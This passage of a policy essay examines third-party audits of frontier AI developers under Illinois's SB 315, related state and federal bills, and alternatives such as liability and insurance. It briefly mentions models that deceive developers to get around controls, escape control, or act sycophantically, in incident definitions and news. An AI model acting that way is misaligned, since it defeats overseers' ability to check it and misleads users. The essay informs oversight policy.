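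Kudon replied that a small firm that adapts a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer, because the Act adds the computing used for the original training to any used for later changes. That may be right, and the firm would then have to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need an audit. Kudon also said that $500 million will not be much money as AI grows. A company with revenue of $50 million that triples every year would pass that threshold in just over two years, but the same audit would then take a far smaller share of its revenue.

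The Act causes little delay, because its audits are annual and releases don't have to wait for them. OpenAI proposed a slower process in September 2026, when it urged Congress to require independent assessment and evaluations that a model must go through before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### Too few auditors and no settled standard

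Kudon also objected that no company in the United States is accredited to audit the most advanced models, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Bos makes the same point. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bos argues that none exist for the safety of these models, so a company would risk a fine for not meeting a requirement that is impossible to meet.

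Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that supports the law, replied that both specialist firms that only evaluate AI and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG can do the work. Both sides may be right, because they seem to have different work in mind. An accounting firm can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the results and had the right manager sign the release. It probably couldn't judge whether those tests would catch a model that can help build a weapon. The Illinois audit consists mostly of checks of procedure, so the shortage matters less there than it would for a full model audit.

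Another reply is that the audits don't begin until 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* argues that this leaves enough time for auditors to get ready, and that the law itself will draw people into the trade. That seems plausible, since a firm has little reason to train AI auditors before anybody has to hire them. But nobody yet knows how many will be ready.

At least one critic of the bill came to support it. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. Amendments then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with frontier safety experts. Two weeks later Curran became a chief co-sponsor, according to the bill's history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

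Other states are trying to supply the missing accreditation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian laws from 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for the organisations that verify AI systems. The framework is voluntary, so developers don't have to use those organisations, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

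Ninia Linero of TechNet, another industry group, feared that without national standards auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". But writing standards early also carries a risk. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania who welcomed the Illinois bill, worried that its modest requirements might become the long-term norm. An earlier draft of SB 813 offered a way to limit both risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a commission would have written minimum standards based on existing law and separate, more advanced standards that reflected emerging practice. The minimum could then stay stable while the advanced standards changed.

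### Trade secrets and stolen weights

An auditor with access to a developer's weights and security plans could leak them, and might be easier to steal from than the developer. The Illinois Act requires the developer to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. To limit the security risk, the Act lets the developer require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

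These restrictions make second checks harder, because an auditor who leaves without copies can't easily show a second auditor what a conclusion was based on. Second checks were part of the package of measures that worked in Gujarat.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can ask to see the report, but the Act entitles them only to a copy with the same redactions. Brundage and colleagues would sometimes give a regulator the full report.

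### How the audit duty reached the statute book

In 2024, two years before Illinois required audits, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same objection to rules aimed at models.

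A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires developers to publish safety plans, gives them and the public a way to report serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and sets fines, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) and others. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in late 2025. Advocates wanted both laws to require audits, but neither final law includes that requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislature weakened its bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

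SB 53 follows a principle its supporters call "trust but verify". Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state gets powers to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Without an auditor, the state has to do most of the verifying itself, and the study concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

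Illinois's SB 315 added a requirement for an auditor. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the three states' laws will act as a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models sell them in all three.

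### What an Illinois auditor must check

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. Also from 1 January 2028, the company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages models that only its own staff use. The company must also publish a report with each new model and must not make materially false statements about these risks.

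The auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any serious departures and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. This is a governance audit that checks compliance, and the Act does not require the auditor to test any models.

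NYU Stern's centre sees this modesty as a strength, because experts still dispute what a safety benchmark should contain. The weakness is that each company writes much of the standard it has to meet. Suppose one developer promises 500 hours of expert testing for help with biological weapons and completes 400, while another promises "appropriate" testing and completes 40. The auditor might well fault the first and pass the second. The centre accepts that the audits will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks, but an annual audit gives a cautious company some reason to make its framework vaguer.

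The Act lets a company choose its own auditor, but it bars financial ties between them and forbids the company to make the auditor's pay depend on the result. A company that misses an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If an audit really did cost $2 million, a company that cared only about money would skip the first audit, because the fine would be smaller than the bill, but would pay for the second.

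### Where the newer bills stand

None of the federal bills is law, and neither is California's latest.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would examine the developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Introduced in the US House on 23 July | Independent auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Released by one of the original sponsors | Independent verification organisations |
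| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the US Senate | Independent verification organisations, with government approval before release |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Introduced on 7 December | Evaluators assigned by the state |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it with support from Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports, partly to avoid different rules in each state (the sponsors' summary is in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI partly endorsed this version in September. Two days later, no AI bill had reached the House floor, although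 11 had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find the new version the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. That bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

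Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Great American AI Act is still a draft, which would override for three years state laws on the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. If Congress passed it in that form during 2027, it could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

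California's ASSURE Act (AB 1) would toughen SB 53. Its audit-like provision applies to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A spending threshold would cover a company that trains very large models before it earns much revenue, which the Illinois revenue test would miss. The state would also choose the evaluators, so companies could not pick lenient ones. In *RTFB*, a sympathetic commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would cut the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses for systemic risk.

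The six companies' voluntary promise to the White House to hire auditors is one of four goals that now have deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan reports that the deadline for agreeing on standards for the companies' internal controls is in January, after the auditors arrive. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that the "critical areas" those controls should monitor are still undecided. Bos's complaint about auditors without standards applies here at least as well as in Illinois. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and have the government set the standards.

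### What the alternatives need to know

A legislature could work on other rules instead of audits. Each of those rules depends on information that somebody has to collect, and an audit supplies some of it.

| Rule | Information it needs | Does an audit supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Whether the developer took reasonable care, and whether the model caused the damage | Often the first, rarely the second |
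| Insurance | How likely and how large the losses are | Only the quality of the company's controls |
| Published safety framework | Whether the company does what it wrote | Yes |
| Incident reports | Prompt news that something went wrong | Too late for the news, but it can find incidents the company left out |
| Government testing | Access to the model, and experts to test it | Partly; it can confirm that officials tested the version in use |
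| Consumer law | What the company told customers, and whether it was true | Yes, if the claim is specific enough to check |

**Liability** avoids the problem of missing standards, because a court can decide after the event whether a developer was careless. It can also cover harms that no legislator foresaw. But it gives a company too little reason to be careful if victims often fail to prove their case. Let c be the yearly cost of a safeguard, Δp the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster, D the damage, and q the chance that a court makes the company pay. A company that cares only about money will buy the safeguard if

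Δp × q × D > c

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth having because it prevents $10 million of expected damage. But if claimants win only 30% of the time, it saves the company only $3 million in expected liability, which is less than it costs. An auditor's record that the company knew of the safeguard and declined it might double the claimants' chances, raising the saving to $6 million and making the safeguard worth buying. The record wouldn't help if the company couldn't pay the damages. A company with $200 million to lose would save at most $2 million, even if claimants were certain to win.

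The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. The Illinois Act gives individuals no new right to sue. It also exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so a claimant would probably need a court's help to get one.

Insurers could do some of an auditor's work by inspecting a developer before they set its premium. They can price common losses, such as small privacy leaks, from past claims, but they have almost no past claims to use for catastrophes. If five developers had each operated for five years without a $1 billion disaster, an insurer could be 95% confident only that the yearly rate per developer was below about 11%. A fair premium for full cover would be more than $110 million a year at that rate, but only $1 million if the true rate were 0.1%.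 An audit can help the insurer rank developers by the quality of their controls, but it can't determine where in that range the price belongs.

Published frameworks cost the least, since the company writes down what it already claims to do. They also depend the most on an audit, because outsiders can read the company's promises but usually can't see whether staff kept them.

**Incident reports** reveal problems faster than a yearly audit could. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. But the rule covers only what the law defines as an incident. Under the Illinois Act, developers must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it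 and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met California's threshold, and that much of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure. The ASSURE Act would cover such cases.

**Government testers** don't depend on the developer for fees, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons that a private auditor may not have. They need skilled staff, and the size of the EU's evaluation unit, 36 people, suggests that such staff are scarce. Testers who see only the model can't tell whether the company's managers ignored a warning.

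**Consumer law** already exists and needs no threshold for computing power. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI rely on similar law. Investigators can subpoena emails that auditors might never see in a cooperative audit, but they usually do so only after they suspect a violation. A regular audit could show earlier whether a company's safety testing matched its advertising.

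Audits therefore compete with these rules less than the phrase "other rules" implies. There is a stronger case for relying on the alternatives where harms are frequent and victims can recognise them, because claims, complaints and prices then provide much of the information an auditor would.

### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

The Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes its developer's or user's control. The Act excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, which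 is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

Most of the documented harms from ordinary use fall outside this definition. If bad advice from a chatbot contributed to 100 separate deaths in a year, those deaths would not count, because they did not happen in one incident and bad advice isn't on the list. Discrimination, leaks of personal data and misplaced trust don't count either. California's and New York's laws are similarly narrow, according to MultiState.

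There are practical reasons to audit catastrophic risk and everyday harm separately. An auditor of catastrophic risk needs security clearance or something like it, deep access, and knowledge of a handful of developers. An auditor of everyday harm needs records of real use and knowledge of the law in a particular field, and may have thousands of deployers to examine. Suppose six developers each pay $2 million for a catastrophic-risk audit and 10,000 deployers each pay $20,000 for an everyday-harm audit. The totals would be $12 million and $200 million, so the objection about expense may apply more strongly to audits of everyday harm, even though each one is cheaper.

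The laws now in force require little of either. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no independent audit, and the Illinois audit requirement doesn't take effect for more than a year. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring tools, the EU's yearly platform audits cover only the largest online services, and its Code of Practice on systemic risks is voluntary. Even after the Illinois audits begin, OpenAI could release a model as sycophantic as the one it withdrew in April 2025 and still pass its audit.
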